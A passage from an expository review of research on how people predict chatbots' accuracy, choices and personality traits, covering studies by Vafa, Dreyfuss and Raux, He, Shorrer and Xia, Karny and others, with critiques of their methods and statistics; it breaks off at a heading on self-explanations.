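Unlike a loan model, which takes a handful of fields, a chatbot takes any question, so its users have seen it answer almost none of the questions they might ask. They use the answers they have seen to guess how well it will answer a new question. Someone who gets a correct explanation of a clause in their lease may well trust the same chatbot with a question about their tax return.

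This person predicts whether the next answer will be right, not what it will be, so experiments on such guesses don't measure simulation accuracy. These experiments still matter for oversight, because overseers make the same guess when they decide what to use a model for.

### Belief before and after one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, described this guess in symbols. Let *f* be the model, *x* a question that a person might ask, and *x′* a question that they see the model answer. Before seeing that answer, the person thinks the model has a probability *b*(*x* | *f*) of getting *x* right. Afterwards, they think the probability is *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). The change in belief is

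Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

The *human generalization function*, written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the rule people use to go from an answer they have seen to a belief about a question they haven't asked. Suppose someone gives a chatbot a 70% chance of answering a question about metabolism correctly, sees it get a chemistry question wrong, and lowers that estimate by 20 points, to 50%. If they had seen it answer a question about a TV sitcom instead, they would probably have stayed at 70%.

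People then use the model for the questions they think it will get right. As a result, a model that can answer everything a rival can, and more, may still score worse than the rival. This can't happen on an ordinary benchmark, because every model gets the same questions.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One, the arithmetic model, can do nothing else. The other, the calculus model, can also answer questions on multivariable calculus but not on single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly works out that the arithmetic model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the calculus model can do all of mathematics.

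Suppose the user has 100 questions: 40 on arithmetic, 30 on single-variable calculus and 30 on multivariable calculus.

| | Arithmetic model | Calculus model |
|---|---|---|
| Could answer correctly, of all 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Questions the user gives it | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the user receives | 0 | 30 |
| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 70% |

The calculus model is the more able of the two and makes all the errors, but it also gives the user 30 more right answers. Whether the user is worse off with it depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −*α*, the arithmetic model is worth 40 to the user and the calculus model is worth 70 − 30*α*. They are worth the same when *α* is 1. When *α* is 9, the calculus model is worth −200.

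Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible whenever the stronger model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. They do this simply by assigning the stronger model a question it gets wrong and the weaker model one it gets right, so the proof doesn't show how often real users choose this badly.

### Finding the answers that change people's minds

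To see how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran a survey with 16,347 questions from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two collections that researchers use to test language models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, such as law and chemistry. The questions from BIG-Bench Hard came from 22 tasks that its makers chose to be difficult for models. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. They did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey never named the model.

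In a pilot with random pairs, most answers changed nobody's belief. The questions form about 267 million ordered pairs, so random sampling would have spent most of the budget on pairs like the sitcom and the metabolism question. The researchers instead used a *bandit* method, which mostly tries options that look promising but also explores others. They split the survey into seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, the type of network in one of the hotel-review detectors, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions.

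This produced 18,480 judgments. A final round added 492 test pairs, each judged by at least eight people but counted as one judgment, for a total of 18,972 across the 79 tasks. In that round, 43% of pairs changed the majority's belief, but this percentage doesn't measure how often people generalize in ordinary use, because the researchers picked two thirds of the pairs for being likely to cause a change.

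People's generalizations were fairly regular. Given one test pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them in the right order 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right. BERT would probably do worse on ordinary pairs, since the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of predictions. Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones.

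### Comparing models at low and high stakes

Vafa and colleagues then asked which models best fit people's expectations. They gave eight models, including GPT-4, 500 sampled pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate what a person would believe after seeing each first answer. They used beliefs about unnamed models to simulate decisions about whether to use each of the eight, instead of having people make those decisions.

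Their score rewards belief in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong, where doubt is 1 minus belief:

score = (total belief in right answers + *α* × total doubt about wrong answers) / (number right + *α* × number wrong)

A person who loses *α* from an error and gains 1 from a right answer should use the model only when they believe its chance of being right is above *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The table shows the scores of four of the models.

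| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when errors have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident in those models.

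The evidence for this is much weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scores only 0.013 below the best model, and the paper gives no margin of error. Under a second scoring rule, GPT-4 also ranks last at 99%, but it ranks first at 95%.

The bigger problem is the division by the number of wrong answers. At 99%, the score is almost exactly people's average doubt about the model's wrong answers, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. Making fewer mistakes doesn't in itself raise a model's score. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and people believe each wrong answer with 61% confidence. Another gets 30 wrong, and people believe those answers with 62% confidence. The second model scores lower, but if people accept answers in proportion to their belief, they will accept about 19 of its wrong answers and 37 of the first model's.

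The simulated users also formed the same expectation after the same result from GPT-4 or Alpaca, because their beliefs depended only on the two questions and on whether the first answer was right. Real users know which model they are using and see many of its answers.

The individual failures are more convincing than the ranking. Llama-2 correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar of income a household would spend, which made participants more confident that it could do a line of simple arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another case, it kept track of who was playing which position in a football team, then failed on an almost identical problem.

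A small follow-up suggests that people make such guesses more accurately about other people than about models. Participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing which came from humans and which from language models. Their confidence matched the humans' later performance more closely than the models'. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is weak evidence at best, but it fits the idea that people judge chatbots by rules they learned from judging each other.

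### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

One of the survey's participants gave this reason for a change of belief: "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied this reasoning as a case of *human projection*, expecting an AI to find easy or hard what humans do. In their model, a person perceives the difficulty of a task for the AI as

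perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI

where *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). The person also thinks of ability as a single quantity. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, answered 82% correctly and did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

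People, however, expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder. A group of 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results, and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which is close to its real rate. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their expectations of ChatGPT fell by about three points for every ten-point increase in human difficulty. Expectations of a person fell twice as fast, perhaps because participants thought machines were better at mathematics in general.

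Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their prediction for another. For each additional ten points of difficulty in the first problem, a success raised their prediction by 1.6 points more, and a failure lowered it by 0.8 points less. But how hard a problem was for humans hardly affected ChatGPT's results, so a success on a hard problem was no better a sign than a success on an easy one.

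### Giving the AI all of the work

People who think of ability as a single quantity will tend to use an AI for everything or for nothing. If it beats humans at hard problems, they infer that it has more ability and so must beat humans at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people still reason this way after plenty of experience.

Participants chose either a random human or an AI to solve each of 60 mathematics problems, then saw whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type. The best choice was humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

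For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both types of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. The black box made people less optimistic about the AI from the start, but adjusting for this hardly changed the difference in overuse.

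It is less certain that the black box led to better decisions. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced overuse but did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants hadn't realised which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school" and reran the experiment with the smaller sample.

The 12-point gap that participants needed to notice was also hard to detect over 60 rounds. Even someone who gave the AI all 30 easy problems would have seen a success rate with a standard error of about nine points. Overuse made little difference to the number of problems solved. The best choice would solve 14.4 of the final 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI. Some people who chose the AI for both kinds of problem may have been misled by chance results, or may not have cared much about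 the difference. Neither possibility explains why the human-like presentation made overuse more common.

### Two useless answers about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with a real chatbot, Dewey, on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have already checked, so its answers are good but sometimes belong to a different question. When asked which car seat brand to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

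The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable misreadings of the question for one group and strange answers for the other, though separate raters had judged both kinds equally useless.

After the strange mistakes, people's estimate of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80% further than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of the strange-mistakes group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the strange-mistakes group (about 6 people) had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15). Because so few people used Dewey, the difference in the choice of link is much better evidence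 than the difference in use.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so they can't both have been right. But Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. Most users know little about how a chatbot works, so it may be entirely rational for them to start from what they know about people. Someone who assumed nothing would have to learn about each type of task separately, which could take so long that they gave up on a useful tool.

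### Expecting abilities to rise and fall together

People have expectations about which questions will be hard for an AI, and also about how its abilities relate to each other. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 crowd workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and a teammate's, who was either another person or an "AI system". Two thirds of the workers then saw the real scores.

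Workers who never saw the scores thought the AI had beaten them by 3.0 points per set on average, compared with 0.8 for a human teammate. Feedback lowered these estimates quickly at first, but after 15 rounds, people paired with a strong teammate still rated the AI about 0.6 points above the human, although the researchers had matched the two for accuracy.

People expected the AI's scores on different topics to move together much more than a person's. Those with a weak AI teammate at first expected similar scores in art history, video games and cities. After disappointing first results, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including video games and mathematics, where they had been underestimating the AI. By the last round, they rated some topics above others, but by less than the real differences.

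Some of this caution is statistically sound. Before the final round, participants had seen only three scores per topic, and a score out of 12 can easily be two points off by chance, so it makes sense to rely on the overall average. But they relied on it more for the AI than for human teammates whose scores varied about as much, and chance variation in the scores can't explain that difference.

Another weakness is that the "AI system" could be a different language model in each topic, because Kelly and colleagues picked a model for each topic that scored about as well as the human teammate. Participants who assumed that one system's abilities would be related were wrong about this mix of models, but they might have been closer to the truth about a single model.

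### What newer experiments find

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues looked for projection again and mostly didn't find it. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it got right.

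People bid less after seeing more errors, but the type of error made little difference. Those who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid $0.25. The difference was not significant, and an effect of more than about four cents is unlikely given the data. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after seeing five failures on simple diagrams than after seeing five on complex ones. Familiarity with AI may therefore weaken projection, but this needs a separate test.

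The average bid could also hide what people learned, because someone who notices that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Bids were also an insensitive measure. Raising the error rate from 10% to 50% lowered the expected reward by 20 cents, assuming the tool kept performing as it had, but lowered the average bid by only six cents. Anthis and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so their experiment is evidence about recent users rather than recent models.

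Another experiment found that opinions of an AI carry over between unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel and questions about images. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses what appear to be the same data, participants saw an answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. When the rating at the end of one task was one standard deviation higher, the starting rating in the next was on average about a third of a standard deviation higher, regardless of how accurate the AI actually was in that next task.

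Some of this guessing is reasonable, because a system that is good at grammar is probably better than average at other things too. The original paper is therefore too strict in treating it as irrational and holding that people should start each task afresh. But it is hard to know which answers predict others. For example, *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that language models' answers to a survey about risk predicted how risky their advice was, but their choices between lotteries did not.

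### Whether more even abilities would help

GPT-3.5's flat 82% is out of date. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 14.25 out of 15 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a mathematics competition far harder than a school test. If a model gets nearly every school problem right, people who expect it to struggle where humans do will underestimate it on the hard problems but will rarely overestimate it on the easy ones.

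Performance can still be uneven across kinds of task, which researchers call *jaggedness*. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose an index to measure it. They express a model's score on each task as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capped at three, and take the standard deviation of those numbers. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual puzzles, and the index fell to 0.91. The researchers chose these two tasks to illustrate the method, so the fall doesn't show that models are becoming more even overall.

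If a model were equally far above people at everything, success at one kind of task would be a good sign for the others, and the people in Kelly and colleagues' experiment would have been right to expect abilities to be correlated. But the index only compares whole tasks, while users guess about single questions. It would reduce GPT-3.5's results on the school test to a single number, hiding that the model failed easy problems as often as hard ones. Because of the cap, a model far above people on two tasks would also score zero, or perfectly even, even if it makes many more errors on one than on the other.

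General improvement may not even out a model's abilities anyway. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge in which the pylons are things it knows and the planks between them are guesses. If 2-metre and 8-metre spans alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is

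0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Similarly, if new knowledge is spread evenly, a larger model could make fewer errors everywhere and remain just as uneven in relative terms. But developers can also work on the weak spots, and Gemini's visual score did rise much more than its mathematics score.

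*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a different reason to expect unevenness to last. It argues that people notice their weaknesses and make up for them, as when a student works harder after a bad mark, whereas models often lack this ability. On this view, people's intuitions about how an AI's performance carries over from task to task will stay unreliable until models can do the same.

A model that answered 98% of questions correctly in every subject would still make about 20 errors in a thousand answers, and its earlier successes wouldn't help users find them.

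A model can also be predictable without resembling people. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless for almost everything else, but nobody is surprised by what they can't do. A model with uneven abilities could be just as safe to rely on if its users knew where it fails.

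## Predicting a chatbot's choices and personality

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer that is right for everyone, such as how much of one's savings to put into shares or how much to give to charity. Someone who asks for this kind of advice needs to know what the chatbot tends to choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) paid people to predict such choices and compared each prediction with the model's output. Their experiment therefore comes much closer to measuring simulation accuracy than the experiments on correct answers do.

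### Ten decisions by GPT-4o

In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions of their own for small sums. The decisions involved risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy. In one, people had 100 tokens, worth ten cents in total, and could invest any number of them, with a 35% chance of tripling their investment and a 65% chance of losing it. In another, they could give some of their 100 tokens to a stranger, who would receive two tokens for each one given.

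They then predicted what an "AI chatbot" had chosen on behalf of a busy user in the same nine problems and one new one. They could read the chatbot's instructions but didn't know it was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice earned another ten cents.

The table shows the averages for six of the problems.

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
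|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens invested, of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given away, of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens given away, of 100, if the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People expected GPT-4o to cooperate about half the time, as they did themselves, but it nearly always defected. When a gift would double in value, people expected GPT-4o to give a third of its tokens, but it gave nearly two thirds.

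In September 2025, another 300 people made the same nine decisions and predicted the other participants' choices. They were much more accurate, so people are not simply bad at guessing averages. In the game with doubled gifts, for example, the participants predicted 25 tokens and the true average was 21.

### Projecting the average person and projecting oneself

Earlier experiments found that people expect an AI to struggle where humans do. Here, they projected preferences instead of difficulty, and they could have done so in two ways. With *anthropomorphic projection*, people expect the AI to choose what the average human would. With *self-projection*, they expect it to choose what they would choose themselves. He, Shorrer and Xia separated the two with this model of a person's prediction:

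prediction = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here *r* is the share of the gap between the AI and the average human that people anticipate, and *ρ* (rho) is the weight they put on their own choice. A low *r* means strong anthropomorphic projection, and a high *ρ* means strong self-projection. A person with *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0 predicts the AI perfectly.

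Suppose the average human gives away 40 tokens and the AI gives 80, with *r* = 0.25 and *ρ* = 0.4. A person who would give 60 predicts 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.25 × 40 = 58. A person who would give 20 predicts 42. Their average prediction is 50, and it would still be 50 if *ρ* were zero, because the effects of their own generosity cancel out. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from the average prediction and *ρ* from the differences between people's predictions.

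To estimate *r*, the researchers used a measure they call *relative prediction accuracy*:

accuracy = 1 − (distance from prediction to AI) / (distance from prediction to AI + distance from prediction to average human)

In the example, the average prediction of 50 is 30 tokens from the AI's choice and 10 from the human average, so the accuracy score is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. A score of 1 means the average prediction matches the AI, and 0 means it matches the average human. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems.

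The measure works only if the prediction lies between the human average and the AI's choice, which it doesn't in the investment problem. People invested 32.0 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would invest 36.5, but it invested 11.8, so they adjusted in the wrong direction. The formula still gives 0.15 because it doesn't account for direction, whereas solving the model for *r* gives (36.5 − 32.0) / (11.8 − 32.0) = −0.22. The two methods agree in the other eight problems.

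Low scores can also have a simpler cause than projection. People with no idea what a chatbot would do might pick the middle of the scale, which in several problems is close to what the average human chose. That could explain the predictions of 49 for the guessing game, 51% for cooperation and 282 on a scale from 150 to 400. The giving problems are better evidence of projection. In the plain version, the middle of the scale was 50 tokens, which would have been almost exactly right, but people predicted 32 on average.

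The researchers measured self-projection by how strongly people's predictions followed their own choices, and their estimates of this effect, *ρ*, ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the game with doubled gifts, a person who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about five more. Everyone was predicting the same number, so GPT-4o's behavior can't explain why their predictions differed.

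The sum of *r* and *ρ* was between 0.28 and 0.60. It would have been 1 if people had been mixing their own choice with an accurate idea of the AI's, for example by putting 40% of the weight on their own choice and 60% on what the AI really does. So both kinds of projection occurred.

Everyone made their own choices before predicting GPT-4o's, so it is hard to rule out that they just repeated their earlier answers. The tenth problem, giving away some of 200 tokens, was meant to check this, because people hadn't faced it themselves. Those who had been generous in the other giving problems predicted that GPT-4o would be more generous here too, while their investment choices explained little of the difference in predictions. But a person who remembers giving 30 tokens out of 100 can easily double that number. The average prediction was 62, almost twice the 32 that people predicted for 100 tokens.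 Having half the participants predict before they chose would have been a stronger check.

People projected their own choices onto other participants about as strongly as onto GPT-4o. The estimated effect for GPT-4o averaged 87% of the effect for humans. Projection makes more sense when predicting other participants, because a person's own choice is a sample of one from that group.

People were also at a disadvantage because they didn't know which chatbot they were predicting. When the researchers gave the same problems to three other models, the choices varied widely. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro invested all 100 tokens, while GPT-4o invested 12. In the plain giving problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave 31, almost exactly what people had predicted for GPT-4o. A middling guess is sensible when the model is unnamed, but an overseer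 usually knows which model they have and can ask it questions.

### Regular users did no better

He, Shorrer and Xia found little sign that using chatbots teaches people how chatbots choose. People's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were off by about a third of the scale on average, and those who said they used generative AI at least two days a week were 0.1 points closer on a 100-point scale. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points closer to 2.5 points further away, so a large advantage is unlikely. They also found no clear advantage for people who had used ChatGPT or who paid for an AI tool. They call all these estimates precise, but the interval for paying users is wide, from 1.7 points closer to 7.5 points further away.

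This is weak evidence about probing. People reported their own experience with chatbots, and the experiment didn't assign it, so regular users may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. Someone who used a chatbot two days a week might also have used it only to rewrite emails, which wouldn't teach them how a model gambles. Even someone who had asked ChatGPT about investments might have seen different behaviour, because GPT-4o had to answer with only a number and no reasoning in the experiment.

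The 33 participants who copied text from the page during the experiment perhaps came closest to probing the model. Their errors were about 15% smaller, and the researchers suspected that some had put the questions to a chatbot. But getting a chatbot's answer to one question doesn't show that a person can predict its answer to the next. To find out whether probing helps, researchers could let a random half of participants question the model about money for ten minutes, then have everyone predict its choices in new problems.

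### Letting the AI decide

People who misjudge an AI's preferences may hand it decisions they should keep. He, Shorrer and Xia show mathematically that this can make a better-aligned AI do more harm. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the ideal one. The user's own quick guess gives an average loss of 1, and studying the decision properly would take too much time. The AI always misses by 2.1, so its loss is 2.1² = 4.41. The user anticipates only half of that error (*r* = 0.5) and so expects a loss of 1.05² = 1.10. This is still more than the loss from guessing, so the user keeps the decision.

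Now the developer improves the AI so that it misses by 1.9. The user expects a loss of 0.95² = 0.90, which is below 1, and delegates the decision. The real loss is 1.9² = 3.61, so the improvement leaves the user worse off. Self-projection has a similar effect. Users with slightly unusual tastes may wrongly trust the AI to share them, a mistake that users with very unusual tastes avoid. These results are theoretical, and participants in the experiment could not delegate decisions.

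In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people delegated choices between lotteries to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. One version of the model saw 13 of the person's earlier choices, and the other saw instructions the person had written. The first version matched 74% of people's later choices, and the second matched 71%. Each person picked one version to act for them. Excluding people for whom both versions did equally well, 56% picked the version that matched their choices better, which is not significantly more than half.

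This is a harsh test, because "better" depended on 13 lottery pairs. The two versions disagreed on roughly three of them per person, so luck often decided which came out ahead. With about 195 people left after ties, the true share who can pick the better version could be from 49% to 63%. Participants also had to pick without seeing either version make a choice, so Ellis and Huang measured what people expect of an agent before they have tried it.

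### Newer models and the arithmetic of risk

Later GPT models don't share GPT-4o's preference for risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller certain amount, and found the certain amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. For GPT-4.1 it was 7.6 tokens, which is cautious because the gamble pays 10 on average. For GPT-5.1 it was 9.3 and for GPT-5.6 it was 9.5, which they classify as risk-neutral. Many 2026 models seem to work out which option pays more on average and choose it, regardless of what the payoff is or who receives it.

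People who know the rule should find such models easier to predict, and people who expect them to be as cautious as humans should find them harder. In the investment problem above, each token returns 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 tokens on average, so a model that follows the rule would invest all 100. A prediction of 36 would then be even further off than it was for GPT-4o. But nobody has repeated the prediction experiment with these models.

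The rule also has exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was more cautious and more sensitive to context. Its answer changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time, while the answers of the other three leading models didn't change. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 in the text as the most stable of the four, but their figures show the opposite. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own, such as whether it breaks rules to finish a task.

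Some people expect AI to be more calculating than humans. In the guessing game, zero is the lowest possible guess, and it is the best one if all players reason it through and expect the others to do the same. According to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people chose zero more often against language models than against other people, especially if they were good at strategic reasoning. Of the 11 people who chose zero against language models and explained why, six mentioned the models' reasoning ability. Most of the others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that all the players could share the prize. People who chose zero were a small minority, which may be why the average prediction in He, Shorrer and Xia's version stayed so close to the human average.

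### Designing a chatbot and predicting its traits

People who set up a chatbot also need to predict its manner, such as whether it will be warm or tell users what they want to hear. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to it, they rated how strongly it would show each of eight traits, on scales from one trait to its opposite, such as sycophantic to honest. They then had ten minutes to chat with it and revise their instructions. Of the 80 people, 42 saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits.

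The chart and the "correct" answers both came from inside the model, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. To get a score for empathy, the researchers had it answer the same questions under compassionate and under detached instructions, and recorded its internal activity. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction **v** that stands for empathy. If **a** is the model's activity when it has just read a participant's instructions, then

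score = (**a** · **v**) / |**v**|

Each score measures how far the chatbot's internal activity points in the direction of empathy. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, with the ends set by instructions that another AI wrote to be as extreme as possible.

The researchers counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits and dropped one, toxicity, because no chatbot scored above zero on it. Participants misjudged 11 of the remaining 15. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and less serious. However, their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy). People whose instructions produced higher empathy scores tended to expect more empathy, so participants had a fair idea of which chatbots would score higher and were wrong mainly about how high the scores would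 be.

The level of people's predictions is the least trustworthy part of the comparison. A person who rates empathy at 9 out of 10 may only mean "very empathetic", but Karny and colleagues converted this to 0.8, or 80% of the way to the most extreme instructions. They acknowledge that their rating scale may have made people's predictions look too extreme. The 15 traits also overlap. Someone who overrates a chatbot's honesty will usually underrate its sycophancy, because both come from the same rating.

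More importantly, the score does not record what the chatbot did. The researchers checked it against instructions that an AI had written to express each trait at five levels. It tracked the intended level well for empathy and toxicity but poorly for hallucination, where it explained only 34% of the variation. Nobody rated the replies in participants' own conversations. One participant reported that the chart showed honesty as a low priority, despite explicit instructions, and that the chatbot then presented false information. We can't tell from one report how often the score matches the chatbot's behaviour.

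After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than the others did, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1 (*p* = 0.042). But they had also trusted it slightly more before they saw the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.437), so it is doubtful that the chart raised trust.

The chart brought no measured benefit in anticipating behaviour either, but the study measured only perceived understanding, by asking people how well they could predict unintended behaviour. People rated the chatbot's traits only once, before they saw the chart or talked to the chatbot. The study suggests that people start with poor expectations of a chatbot's traits, at least by the model's internal scores, but it can't show whether a conversation corrects them.

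### Rating the traits again after a conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which the same team collected the missing ratings. The 246 participants read a chatbot's instructions, rated six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. The model was a larger Llama with 8 billion parameters, and its instructions made it either a helpful assistant or a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody saw a chart in the first of the two sessions.

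People's ratings were further from the internal scores after the conversation than before it. On the scale from −1 to 1, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Both ratings were compared with the model's scores at the start, so anyone who noticed the chatbot change during the conversation would seem less accurate. Compared with the average score over the whole conversation, the second ratings were off by 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the character. But the researchers didn't compare the first ratings with that average, so it is unclear whether talking to the chatbot made people's judgments worse.

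One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The study counts this as the largest possible error on that trait because the internal score was negative in every turn. But the researchers describe the replies as supportive on the surface, so the participant may well have been right about how the chatbot treats its users.

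In the second session, two thirds of the participants had a chart. After the conversation, their ratings were about a third of a standard deviation closer to the average internal scores than the control group's were. This is to be expected, since the chart showed the kind of score that counted as the right answer. The control group is more relevant to ordinary chatbot use. After two conversations without a chart, they rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a 7-point scale than they had at the start (*p* = 0.046), although their ratings of its traits were no more accurate. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, but the rise is only just significant and the measure of accuracy is questionable.

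Even the second ratings described a conversation that had already happened. A direct test of prediction would have people talk to a chatbot and then predict how it will reply to new messages. Independent readers would judge how warm or flattering the actual replies are.

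## Asking a language model to explain itself

Someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will do next can ask it for the reasons behind its answers. These reasons are called a *self-explanation*. A loan officer who reads why a model advised against one application may feel able to guess its advice on the next. In the income and bike-rental experiments, separate software explained the model, but in a self-explanation the model that gives the answer also writes the reasons for it.

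Researchers test self-explanations with counterfactual simulation. A model answers a question and gives its reasons. A predictor, either a person or another language model, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question, with or without seeing those reasons. If the reasons are a good guide to the model's behaviour, predictions should be more accurate when the predictor sees them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) first applied this test to explanations that language models write in their own words.

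### Reasons that GPT-4 did not follow

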